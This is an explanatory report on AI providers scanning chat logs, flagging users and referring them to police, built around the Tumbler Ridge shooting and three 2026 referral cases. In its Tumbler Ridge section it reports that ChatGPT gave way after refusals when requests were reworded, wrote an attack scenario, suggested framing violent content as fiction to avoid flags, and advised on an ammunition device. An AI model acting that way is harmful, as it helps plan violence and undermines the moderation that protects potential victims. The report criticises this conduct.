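# Should AI chat logs feed risk profiles of the people who wrote them?

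## How a conversation becomes a record about its author

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and draft text, and many people also use them to talk through their worries. The companies that provide them (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude) store the conversations on their own servers and use software to check them for signs of violence, abuse and suicide. The software may flag a message, a conversation or an account for closer attention. A risk profile is any judgement the provider then stores about how dangerous or endangered the user seems, whether it is a single tick on an account or a written summary.

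*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that show why people argue about this practice. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but told no one outside the company. Eight months later the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her.

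A provider may be the only party that sees an attack coming and can prevent it, which is a strong argument for acting on such signs. But people also type rage, fantasies, thriller plots and thoughts of death into these programs without ever acting on them, and a provider that gives those words to the police exposes someone who has prepared nothing to a criminal investigation.

### One message, five stages

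Suppose a warehouse worker tells ChatGPT that if his foreman humiliates him again, he will come back with his brother's rifle. He may mean it, or he may be venting or trying out a line for a story. Cheon and colleagues divide the path such a message can take into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use.

During the conversation, the provider holds the text to produce a reply, and nobody has added anything to it. The user still has some say over what happens to it. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, for instance, a chat the user deletes leaves the company's storage within 30 days.

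Detection gives the same text a second purpose, which is to judge it. In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a notice of 28 April, the company names four kinds of tool for this:

- A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples, which sorts each new text into a category or gives it a score.
- A reasoning model works from written instructions. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes one such model, it takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a decision together with its reasons. Staff can rewrite the policy when a new kind of harm appears, at the price of a slower answer.
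- Hash matching turns an image or video into what OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* calls a digital fingerprint, which software can compare with the fingerprints of known material. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.)
- A blocklist is a list of banned items, such as particular words or links, that software checks for.

Hash matching can't detect a newly typed threat, and a blocklist that stopped every message containing "rifle" would also stop hunters' messages. Detecting the warehouse worker's message therefore falls mostly to the first two tools. If one of them flags it, the provider holds both the text and the flag, and may keep the flag longer. Anthropic, for example, may keep a chat that its systems flag as breaking its rules for up to two years, and the safety scores attached to that chat for up to seven. Anyone who consulted the record in year six could find a score but no conversation to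 check it against.

At review, OpenAI's trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. Reviewers can dismiss the case as low risk, find a breach of the rules or a sign that the user may carry out violence, or refer it for closer review. Cases that point to serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which rates the overall risk using "structured criteria". Cheon and colleagues observe that OpenAI's public documents do not specify these criteria. Review adds a human assessment and context to the file, so a complaint about the foreman from three weeks ago may now count as evidence of what tonight's message meant.

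Providers restrict who can read conversations. OpenAI's reviewers work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. Anthropic says that, for its most capable models, no staff can read retained conversations by default, and human review happens only through a controlled path, such as after an automated flag. Review surely clears some people who were flagged for writing fiction or making bad jokes. But reviewers judge from what the user typed and did on the service, and can't ask people such as the user's foreman or brother.

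OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Since the Tumbler Ridge case, it no longer requires the user to have specified a target, a means and a time. It may give the police all or part of the conversation along with account information, which links the text to a person. The Stored Communications Act, the US statute on when communications companies may hand over what their customers write, permits but does not require disclosure in emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the act directly covers AI chatbots.

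In the last stage, investigators, prosecutors and courts hold the text, and its purpose shifts from preventing harm to punishing it. The Florida charge was for making written threats, so the message itself was the alleged crime. By then the provider has no control over what happens next.

Each handover looks like a small step from the one before it. Software reads a message, then an employee checks the software, then the employee calls someone who can help. Cheon and colleagues therefore compare every stage with the original conversation, rather than with the previous stage, to show the overall change. The general name for this problem is function creep, in which data collected for one purpose comes to serve others. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it more strictly, as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data system properly does.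 Under this definition, the system must become a different kind of thing, not just grow, without anyone having clearly decided that it should.

### Referral and the warrant

Police can also request a conversation, and quite different safeguards then apply. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), a US agency needs a warrant or its equivalent to get chat content, but a subpoena, which is easier to obtain, is enough for other information. OpenAI discloses only what the legal document specifies. It tells the user beforehand unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when notice would endanger someone. In an emergency, an officer doesn't need a warrant but must explain why there is no time to get one and how the data would avert the harm.

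In all of these cases, the state already suspects someone and looks for evidence. In a proactive referral, the provider finds grounds for suspicion in a private conversation and reports them to the state without being asked. No judge reviews the matter first. The level of danger at which the provider decides to report is called the referral threshold, and the provider sets it within the limits of the law.

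For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. It gives no count of proactive referrals. The page also lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse reports, but these are a separate category because US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it.

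### What a provider can do with a flag

Calling the police is one of five things a provider can do, and some do much more harm than others to a user the system has misclassified.

The mildest response to a worrying message is to change the answer. ChatGPT can leave out operational detail about weapons, show local crisis lines, or urge the user to talk to a professional or someone they trust. No outsider learns anything, and a thriller writer who is unnecessarily given a helpline number loses only a few seconds.

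Restricting the account comes next. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page lists warnings, access limits and termination, with a right to appeal. OpenAI aims to ban users immediately for violence, closes their other accounts and tries to detect new ones. A ban keeps a dangerous person from using the tool, but they can carry on planning elsewhere, where the provider can no longer see what they are planning.

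A contact alert notifies a parent or a person the user has chosen. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may notify the parent when its system and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, but it doesn't give the parent access to the chats. Adults have been able to name a trusted contact since May 2026. Cheon and colleagues note that alerts mainly lead to care, whereas a referral can turn the conversation into evidence. The threshold for an alert can therefore be lower, and Meta, which runs an assistant called Meta AI, has said it will alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. Whether an alert helps depends largely on who receives it, since a teenager whose distress is about a parent may not be safer once that parent knows.

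OpenAI also describes referring cases to the police, but only for risks to others. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring cases of self-harm.

Finally, the provider can keep a lasting profile. This is the least visible of the five, and the others create one to some extent even if nobody intends it. OpenAI considers past and repeat violations when it decides on a penalty, so it has to keep a record of them, and it could hardly stop a banned person from opening a new account without keeping something that identifies them. Its safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes on earlier risk signals that ChatGPT can use in later chats, retain more of the substance of what the user wrote. A user can notice and appeal a ban, but is much less likely to contest a note they have never seen.

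### Which setting's rules apply

People who object to using chat logs for risk profiles often say that the conversations were private. Providers can reply that the conversations were never secret, since they were on the providers' servers from the start. Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) offers a way around this impasse by defining privacy as information moving according to the norms of the setting it came from. Under this definition, a person can share a fact widely in one setting and still have their privacy violated when it appears in another.

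Five elements describe any such movement: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as "in confidence" or "as the law requires". *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) compares the transmission principle to a sluicegate. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) gives the example of a patient who accepts that a doctor will share medical details with a specialist, but who would be shocked to learn that the doctor had sold them to a marketing company. The subject, sender and type of information are the same in both cases, but the change in recipient and transmission principle is enough to make the sale a violation.

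A new flow of information can be justified. Nissenbaum would judge it by how it affects the interests of everyone involved, whether its benefits and harms are shared fairly, and whether it serves or damages the purposes of the setting. In medicine, for example, if lax access to records leads people to avoid diagnosis, they and others suffer, and medicine serves its purpose less well.

Nobody has settled what kind of setting a conversation with an AI assistant belongs to. Cheon and colleagues compare it with confidential counselling, posts on a monitored website and private email, and it partly resembles each. People confide in an assistant as they might in a therapist, but the assistant has no professional duty of confidentiality. The company stores and scans the text as it would a public post, although the user wrote it for no audience. Cheon and colleagues start from the position that a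 provider may use a conversation only to answer it, and must justify any further use. They acknowledge that this is a normative choice, not a norm they observed among users. Someone who thinks of the assistant as a company's premises, where the owner may watch for trouble, will put the burden of proof on those who object to further uses, and the theory alone can't show that this view is mistaken.

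### How often a flag is right

Much of the dispute also depends on arithmetic. The base rate is how common something is among everyone you scan for it. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real. When the base rate is very low, even an excellent detector has a poor positive predictive value.

*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) quotes a worked example of a questionnaire that correctly identifies 99% of people who will die by suicide and 99% of those who will not. In a group of 100,000 people where 20,000 will die by suicide, it flags 19,800 of them along with 800 others, so a flag is right 96% of the time. Among 100,000 members of the US public, about 13 will die by suicide. With the same accuracy, the questionnaire flags about 13 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly, so a flag is right 1.3% of the time. Mass attacks are far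 rarer than suicides, so if an equally accurate test were used to find would-be attackers among all of ChatGPT's users, a flag would be right even less often.

Real tools are nowhere near that good. According to *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a systematic review, such algorithms miss more than half of the people who later go to hospital for self-harm or die by suicide, rating them as low risk. Short time windows also make false alarms more common. In a model that Teismann and colleagues built for patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, there are about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction when the window is a year, and about 4,600 when it is a day. A provider that waits for "imminent" danger is using a short window.

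These figures apply only partly to chat logs, because they concern forecasts from questionnaires and medical histories. A man who names a rifle and a foreman has supplied a different kind of evidence. Filtering in stages also helps, because reviewers see only the chats that software has already flagged, and real danger is much more common among those. The same shift raises the questionnaire's figure from 1.3% towards 96%, but how much it improves a provider's referrals is unknown. The software and the reviewer also read the same words, so a story convincing enough to fool one may well fool both.

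Dark thoughts are a weak predictor of what people will do. Teismann and colleagues cite a study that followed more than 80,000 people over four years. Those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who reported none, yet 99.7% of them did not die by suicide. If people with such thoughts come to expect that writing about them frankly will bring the police, some will stop. This is a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech or questions because they fear being watched or punished. It would also leave the provider with less to detect, since it can only detect what people are willing to type.

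Some responses to a flag can be justified even when its positive predictive value is low. If one flag in fifty is real, it is easy to justify showing all fifty users a crisis line but very hard to justify sending armed officers to their homes.

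## Tumbler Ridge: an account banned but not reported

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of someone who later killed eight people. Staff read the conversations and debated calling the police, but the company banned the account and did not tell the police. Because the flag was right, the case is useful for examining what a police report would have changed and what drawbacks a lower threshold for referrals has.

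### From the flag to the attack

The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Mother Jones (2026) reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems flagged her conversations several times that month, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to the Canadian government by Owen and Hayes (2026).

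Human reviewers found that she had broken the usage policy, but people at OpenAI disagreed about whether to tell the police. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Company leaders decided that the chats did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. Both accounts can be true, because a reviewer can be convinced that someone is dangerous without having found a plan.

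OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account, and she opened another. The company has a system to detect banned users who return, but it did not detect her second account.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an education assistant, and then herself. *OpenAI Back in Court Over Canada School Shooter's Use of ChatGPT* (O'Brien and Khan, 2026) reports that 25 people were injured.

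### What OpenAI told the authorities

OpenAI met British Columbia officials the day after the attack and did not mention the account. It is unclear whether OpenAI's representatives at the meeting already knew about it. The provincial government complained in a statement quoted by The Post Millennial that the company had told nobody in government it might hold evidence. The day after the meeting, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, and then gave investigators information about her use of ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI also found the second account and told investigators about it.

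The public learned about the ban from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) followed on 21 February. Three days later Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, and three other ministers met OpenAI to ask for an explanation. On 26 February Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, replied to Solomon in a letter, which is the fullest account OpenAI has given of its decision.

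### How the threshold changed

O'Leary (2026) wrote that in June 2025 OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral, and that it had since made its criteria "more flexible". A conversation can now lead to a referral even if the user never tells ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack, because such a user may still pose a risk of imminent violence. The risk must still be imminent and credible, but reviewers no longer need a stated plan as evidence of it. Mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered it today.

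That is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent". Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban. If imminent means within days or weeks, no attack was imminent in June. OpenAI would refer the same account now only if its reviewers wrongly believed an attack was near, or if "imminent" covered dangers most of a year away. O'Leary did not define the word. The definition matters because far more people might conceivably do something terrible within a year than are about to do it this week.

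The timing of the change is also vague. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago". Taken literally, this means the company began loosening its rule before the attack, while it still had a record of the banned account. Her assurance covers accounts that OpenAI discovers from now on. She did not say whether anyone had revisited cases decided under the old rule, including Van Rootselaar's. Solomon's next demand addressed this gap in early March, when he asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to review every message the company had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

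O'Leary made several other commitments:

- OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct people in distress to help in their own country or region.
- The company would get better at detecting banned users who return.
- It would periodically reassess the thresholds that its automated systems use to detect possible violence.

The automated thresholds determine how many conversations reach a human reviewer. They worked in June 2025, and adjusting them would not have changed the decision that followed, though it might have mattered for the second account.

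### What ChatGPT wrote back

For months the public debated only OpenAI's silence. In September 2026 Mother Jones published a report on the conversations themselves. Its author, national affairs editor Mark Follman, had read "significant portions" of the history in both accounts. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. The accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing, discussions of firearms and explosives, and talk of becoming notorious. Van Rootselaar had also uploaded graphic images of violence and self-harm.

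ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, and she got past the refusals by repeating or slightly rewording what she had asked. In one exchange it declined to write a scenario about an attack on a college campus, then wrote it after a small change in wording and discussed how many people might be hit. She later used her second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. It explained why the earlier material was flagged and suggested presenting violent content as fiction. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of school shootings.

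According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a second Mother Jones report, published in November, describes ChatGPT calling an ammunition device the shooter had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advising her on how to improve it. The November report calls for some caution because it relies on unnamed sources and the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which Mother Jones discloses. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions about the September report.

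If the reports are accurate, these answers would have been a failure even if OpenAI had called the police in June. Preventing them would also have required much less of the company, because an assistant can refuse to help plan an attack without anyone deciding whether the user is dangerous. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate who spoke to Mother Jones in April, distrusts referrals because they produce false alarms, but he thinks a company should be liable if its product encourages people to do harm.

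The answers can also make the June decision look worse than it was. The advice on avoiding another flag and the questions on the last day came from the second account, so nobody reviewing the first could have read them. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and got no reply. If they did flag it, the company missed another chance to act, with much stronger evidence than it had in June. Otherwise, Van Rootselaar may have avoided a flag by following ChatGPT's suggestion. OpenAI could make its detectors more sensitive to violent fiction, but they would then flag more novelists.

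### The apology and the lawsuits

In April 2026, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

The following week, victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. Their claims include negligence, wrongful death, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. One suit was filed on behalf of a 12-year-old girl whom Van Rootselaar critically injured. It also asks the court to make OpenAI keep people banned for violent misuse off ChatGPT and alert the police whenever its systems identify someone who poses a "real-world risk of violence". That wording doesn't require the violence to be imminent, so such an order would set a much lower threshold than the one O'Leary described. Read literally, it would also let a software flag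 trigger a referral before any human had reviewed it.

The New York Times (2026) counted seven suits in April and 30 more, from survivors, at the start of September. In *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the premier attributes the September suits to OpenAI's decision to leave mediation. The province announced its own suit on 21 September (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). By November there were 41 suits, including one from the local school district.

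OpenAI has first tried to move the cases to British Columbia. Its September motions argue that they belong there because they involve the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The institutions responsible for these might also share the blame. The plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could let some families recover little more than funeral costs.

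On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to throw out all the suits, making two main arguments. First, it said that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had argued that they did, comparing it to the duty California places on psychotherapists whose patients threaten someone. He said ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Second, it argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects conversations with a chatbot just as it protects books and video games. The court could accept one argument and reject the other, because the free speech argument mainly concerns what ChatGPT wrote, not whether the company had to warn the police.

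In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chats on 8 December, except for passages with guidance on making weapons or explosives. The parties have 14 days to meet about sealing those passages. OpenAI wanted to keep the chats sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's continuing investigation, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This finding bears on the question Cheon and colleagues left open, but it does not establish that the act can never cover a chatbot. Her order does not decide whether the lawsuits can go ahead.

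After the September revelations, British Columbia's attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held to account. In The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), law professor Robert Diab replies that existing offences will be enough once Parliament passes Bill C-34, a digital safety bill.

### Would a report in June have prevented it?

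A referral could have saved those eight people only if the police had acted on it and their action had taken weapons out of Van Rootselaar's reach or changed her course. The effect would also have had to last until February. O'Leary's letter shows only that OpenAI would now make the referral.

The police already knew about Van Rootselaar. In 2023 officers went to her home after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At some point they took guns from the house, but the authorities later returned them. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalisation, and had dropped out of school several years before the attack. Mother Jones quotes a Canadian commentator who concluded that mental health services and law enforcement had failed the community "on multiple levels".

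Skeptics of referrals can point out that the police had been to the house and taken guns away, but did not prevent the attack. A report about chatbot conversations might have gone into the file and changed nothing. German says more generally that in many cases, people did report a threat and the police did not respond properly.

But the same history would have made the report more useful. To OpenAI's reviewers, Van Rootselaar was one of more than 800 million users, and she had written about shooting people. An officer who knew about the fire, the hospital stay and the guns would have read those conversations very differently. Neither OpenAI nor the police had access to both the chats and the police file. Mother Jones notes that many mass shootings follow this pattern, in which several people each know some of the warning signs but nobody puts them together.

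If the police had received a referral, existing Canadian law would have given them several options. They could have knocked on the door and asked to talk. Section 117.04 of the Criminal Code lets them get a warrant to seize a person's weapons if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person's possession of them endangers anyone's safety. Under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, an officer can take someone to a doctor for examination if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. The officer may rely on what other people report. A criminal charge looks less likely, since the June chats reportedly described violent scenarios without threatening anyone in particular.

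Conversations without a named target or a plan would have been weak grounds on their own for a weapons warrant or a medical examination. Together with the events of 2023, they might have been enough. Even then, a search in June would have helped only if the guns she used in February, which were not the ones police had once seized, were already in the house, or if police attention had made it harder for her to get them later. A hospital stay might have led to treatment, but she had been in hospital before.

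Mother Jones concludes that it is hard to know whether a report would have prevented the attack. That seems right, but it shouldn't excuse the failure to report. A report would probably have improved the odds of preventing it, though nobody could have said by how much from what OpenAI knew in June.

### What the ban did

The ban stopped Van Rootselaar from using one account. It also made her aware that OpenAI had noticed what she was writing, but it alerted nobody who could have checked on her. A threat assessment specialist with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people planning violence often get around bans, saying, "We've seen this a lot." In one recent case, the specialist said, a banned user then used a chatbot to produce threatening material and sent it to the victims from at least ten email accounts.

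A source in Canadian law enforcement suspected that OpenAI was trying to limit its own risk by cutting ties with the banned user and letting her move to another chatbot, but she stayed with ChatGPT. Even a ban that users can evade has some value, because it withdraws a tool that may be feeding an obsession and some people will not bother to return. But if a returning user's new account goes unrecognised, reviewers see its first worrying message without the earlier warning, just when that warning would be most useful. Better detection of returning users would fix this, but it depends on identifying records that would also cover people OpenAI banned by mistake.

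A ban alone is a poor compromise when reviewers are worried enough to debate calling the police, because it does little to protect potential victims and makes the user harder to watch.

### Reporting a plan or reporting a risk

The argument for the lower threshold begins with OpenAI's admission that it would now refer the June account. Someone planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot the place, the weapon and the date, so a rule that requires all three will miss people who leave one out. Attackers often reveal their intentions beforehand, which specialists call leakage. On social media, a classmate or a stranger may see the post and report it, but usually only the provider can see and report a chat with an assistant. An unnecessary police visit, however frightening, is a much smaller harm than eight deaths.

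The reply is that the new rule changes why someone is referred to the police. A user who names a target, a means and a time has set out a plan that the police can investigate. Without those details, the referral rests on an employee's judgement of what kind of person the user is and what they might do, which is much closer to acting on a risk profile. The police may then visit someone who has threatened nobody and prepared nothing. After the attack, OpenAI itself gave this as a reason for restraint, saying that unnecessary police involvement can distress individuals and their families.

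Hindsight also makes the lower threshold look more precise than it is. We now know that one account's owner became a killer, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025 and belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were five, most people would probably want the police to check on all of them. If there were fifty thousand, the police could not do so properly, and nearly all of their visits would be to people who were never going to be violent. Solomon asked OpenAI to review a year of flagged messages, which could have produced that number, but O'Leary's letter does not give it.

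OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over a report it did not make, which gives it an obvious motive to refer doubtful cases. A US threat assessment leader told Mother Jones that companies talk themselves out of reporting for fear of being wrong, and are then left with a documented concern if the person goes on to kill. Robin Feldman, a law professor whom O’Brien and Khan interviewed, also warned that a company that tries to help can seem to accept responsibility for what happens next. That could encourage providers to look less. They already look very little at business accounts, which at OpenAI have more than nine million users, because the contracts largely keep them out of the conversations. One industry source called this a "total blind spot", and a lower referral threshold would not change it.

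The harm from a mistaken referral depends partly on who receives it. A threat assessment team brings together people with mental health and police training, who gather information from several sources before deciding what to do. Such a team could have considered the June conversations alongside the 2023 fire and the hospital record. It could also clear a user who turned out to be writing a thriller. The loosened threshold is much easier to defend if a referral leads to such an inquiry than if it leads straight to a search. OpenAI's behavioural experts can help its reviewers interpret what a user typed, but the direct line that O'Leary promised Canada goes to the police.

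## Three users reported to the police

OpenAI did not tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar before she attacked. In three other cases from 2026, the provider reported the user. OpenAI told the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida man who wrote to ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. Anthropic told the police about a man in San Francisco who named the company's chief executive as his target, and about a woman in Lee County, Florida, who wrote to Claude that she would shoot up the sheriff's office. The three cases had very different outcomes, and they also differ in how much evidence existed outside the chat.

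### Darren Zhou

Zhou was a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs. His girlfriend of six months left him in March. She did it by phone because she feared how he would react in person, according to Ifeng's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the case based largely on the Palm Beach Post. He talked to ChatGPT about the breakup, and over about two months his messages turned to rape, kidnapping and murder. In one he described waiting outside her gym with flowers, then shooting her and himself if she refused to take him back. He also claimed to have bought an AR-15-style rifle, a Glock pistol and a shotgun, and said he was tracking her schedule, according to the arrest affidavit quoted in CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*.

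He was also harassing her directly. She had blocked him, so he texted from numbers he generated with apps. In *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, Berrien describes him sending her just the name of her gym while she was inside it.

OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which passed the records to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office about six days before deputies arrested Zhou on 29 May. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (Ifeng, 2026) reports that deputies also went to check that the woman was safe. She had saved the anonymous texts he sent her. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports from court records that investigators compared the chats with these texts and found details that pointed to Zhou. The texts showed that the man in the chats was pursuing a real woman, and the chats helped identify the sender.

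Zhou had given ChatGPT a target, a means and a time ("by the end of this month"), so OpenAI could have referred him even under the stricter rule it applied to Van Rootselaar. It is not publicly known how long OpenAI had his threats before it contacted the FBI.

The deputy who read the log said that it showed rehearsal and planning, not "vague emotional outbursts". But the log held only Zhou's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If an assistant asks a user what he would do if a woman said no, his answer can look like a plan he volunteered when it is read without the question. The replies would also show whether ChatGPT tried to calm Zhou down or helped him plan. It is unclear from the reports who left them out. OpenAI had a reason to prefer that Florida not see them, since the state's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into the company in April over advice ChatGPT allegedly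 gave to a gunman at Florida State University. But having a motive is not evidence that OpenAI acted on it. The omission probably changed little in Zhou's case, because his texts to the woman were damning on their own.

On 13 August Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. The charges carried up to 25 years in prison. Under the plea deal, the judge withheld adjudication, so Zhou has no felony conviction. He received eight years' probation, the first two with a GPS ankle monitor. He may not contact the woman or possess weapons, and must complete a programme for abusive partners and a mental health evaluation. The judge said he accepted the deal only because the woman had agreed to it.

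Zhou's lawyer said that Zhou had never owned a gun. If that is true, even the best-supported of the three referrals rested partly on invented claims. But Zhou could have bought a gun, and the stalking was real. The referral led to a court order and an ankle monitor to protect the woman from him. She may also have learned from it how far his plans had gone, since he had told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats.

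### The man in San Francisco

On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police report, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises its findings. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday that the man intended to kill its employees, and it banned his account. A spokesperson called this the company's safeguards process "working as intended". The man told the Standard that he had been joking. As of 4 September, the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

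Anthropic did not show the police what the man had written. Daniel Boguslaw, who covered the case for the American Prospect, writes that the company cited an internal policy. Boguslaw objects that the company reported the man for his speech and then withheld the evidence. Common Dreams adds that transcripts would have let officers judge for themselves how serious the threat was.

Withholding the messages has some benefits. Police can still seek a warrant for them, so a judge would have to review the case before the state got the text, which is close to the proposal for court review before a chat is used to punish. It also keeps unrelated confidences in the same chat out of a police file. But a judge needs facts to justify a warrant, and here the police had only the company's summary. They had to decide whether to knock on the door of someone who might have a rifle without knowing if his message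 read like a plan or a bad joke. A short excerpt containing the threat and the surrounding messages would have given them much more information without exposing the whole chat.

The delay of more than three and a half days between the message and the call is also odd. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes Anthropic's policy of sharing user data without legal process when it believes an emergency involves imminent physical harm or death. Anthropic should have called sooner if it thought on Friday that an attack was imminent. If it spent the weekend establishing whether the man was serious, it has not explained how it reached its conclusion.

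### The woman in Lee County

At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that she had got a new gun, and used the words "last chance". According to the arrest report, Anthropic's automated systems flagged the messages, and human reviewers read them and told law enforcement. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies detained her at her home without incident. WINK News, a local station, reported the arrest on 30 September.

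The woman later said she used AI like a "diary", according to Sheriff Carmine Marceno. On 30 September, court records listed a felony charge for a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The court appointed a public defender and set 2 November for her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant hears the charge and enters a plea. The press has not reported an outcome. It is also unclear whether she owned a new gun, or any gun.

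Side by side, the cases look like this:

| | Zhou | San Francisco | Lee County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence outside the chat | Threatening texts to the woman | None reported | None reported |
| Time from message to report | Unknown; messages spanned about two months | More than three and a half days | Unknown; arrest within five days |
| People the report was meant to protect | A former girlfriend and her family | Anthropic's chief executive and staff | Sheriff's office staff |
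| What happened to the user | Guilty plea, eight years' probation, no felony conviction | Account ban; no arrest or charge by 4 September | Felony charge; outcome not reported |

Zhou's case differs from the other two because deputies could check what he had written against texts on someone else's phone. In Lee County, the message that prompted the report is also the main evidence of the crime, and in San Francisco the police did not have the reported message.

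The potential victims also differed in how well they could protect themselves. Anthropic has its own security staff, and a sheriff's office has armed deputies. Zhou's former girlfriend could do little more than block a phone number. Deputies and AI researchers have as much right to safety as she does, but a warning that brings in the police does more for a person who has no other protection.

### Is a message to a machine a threat?

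Florida charged the Lee County woman under section 836.10 of its statutes. The section makes it a crime to send, post or transmit a threat to kill or injure someone, or a threat to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". The offence is a second-degree felony, punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

Prosecutors normally use the law when a threat has a human recipient. In *Virginia Woman Arrested for Making Threats to Florida Officials* (July 2026), for example, Florida's state police agency, FDLE, announced the arrest of a woman over letters to a state representative, a judge and an employee of the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office. The recipient doesn't have to be the person threatened. WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022) covers a boy whom Marceno's deputies arrested under the same law over what he called a joke in a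 text to a friend. Until 2018 the law applied only to threats sent to the person threatened or their family, but legislators widened it after the school shooting in Parkland.

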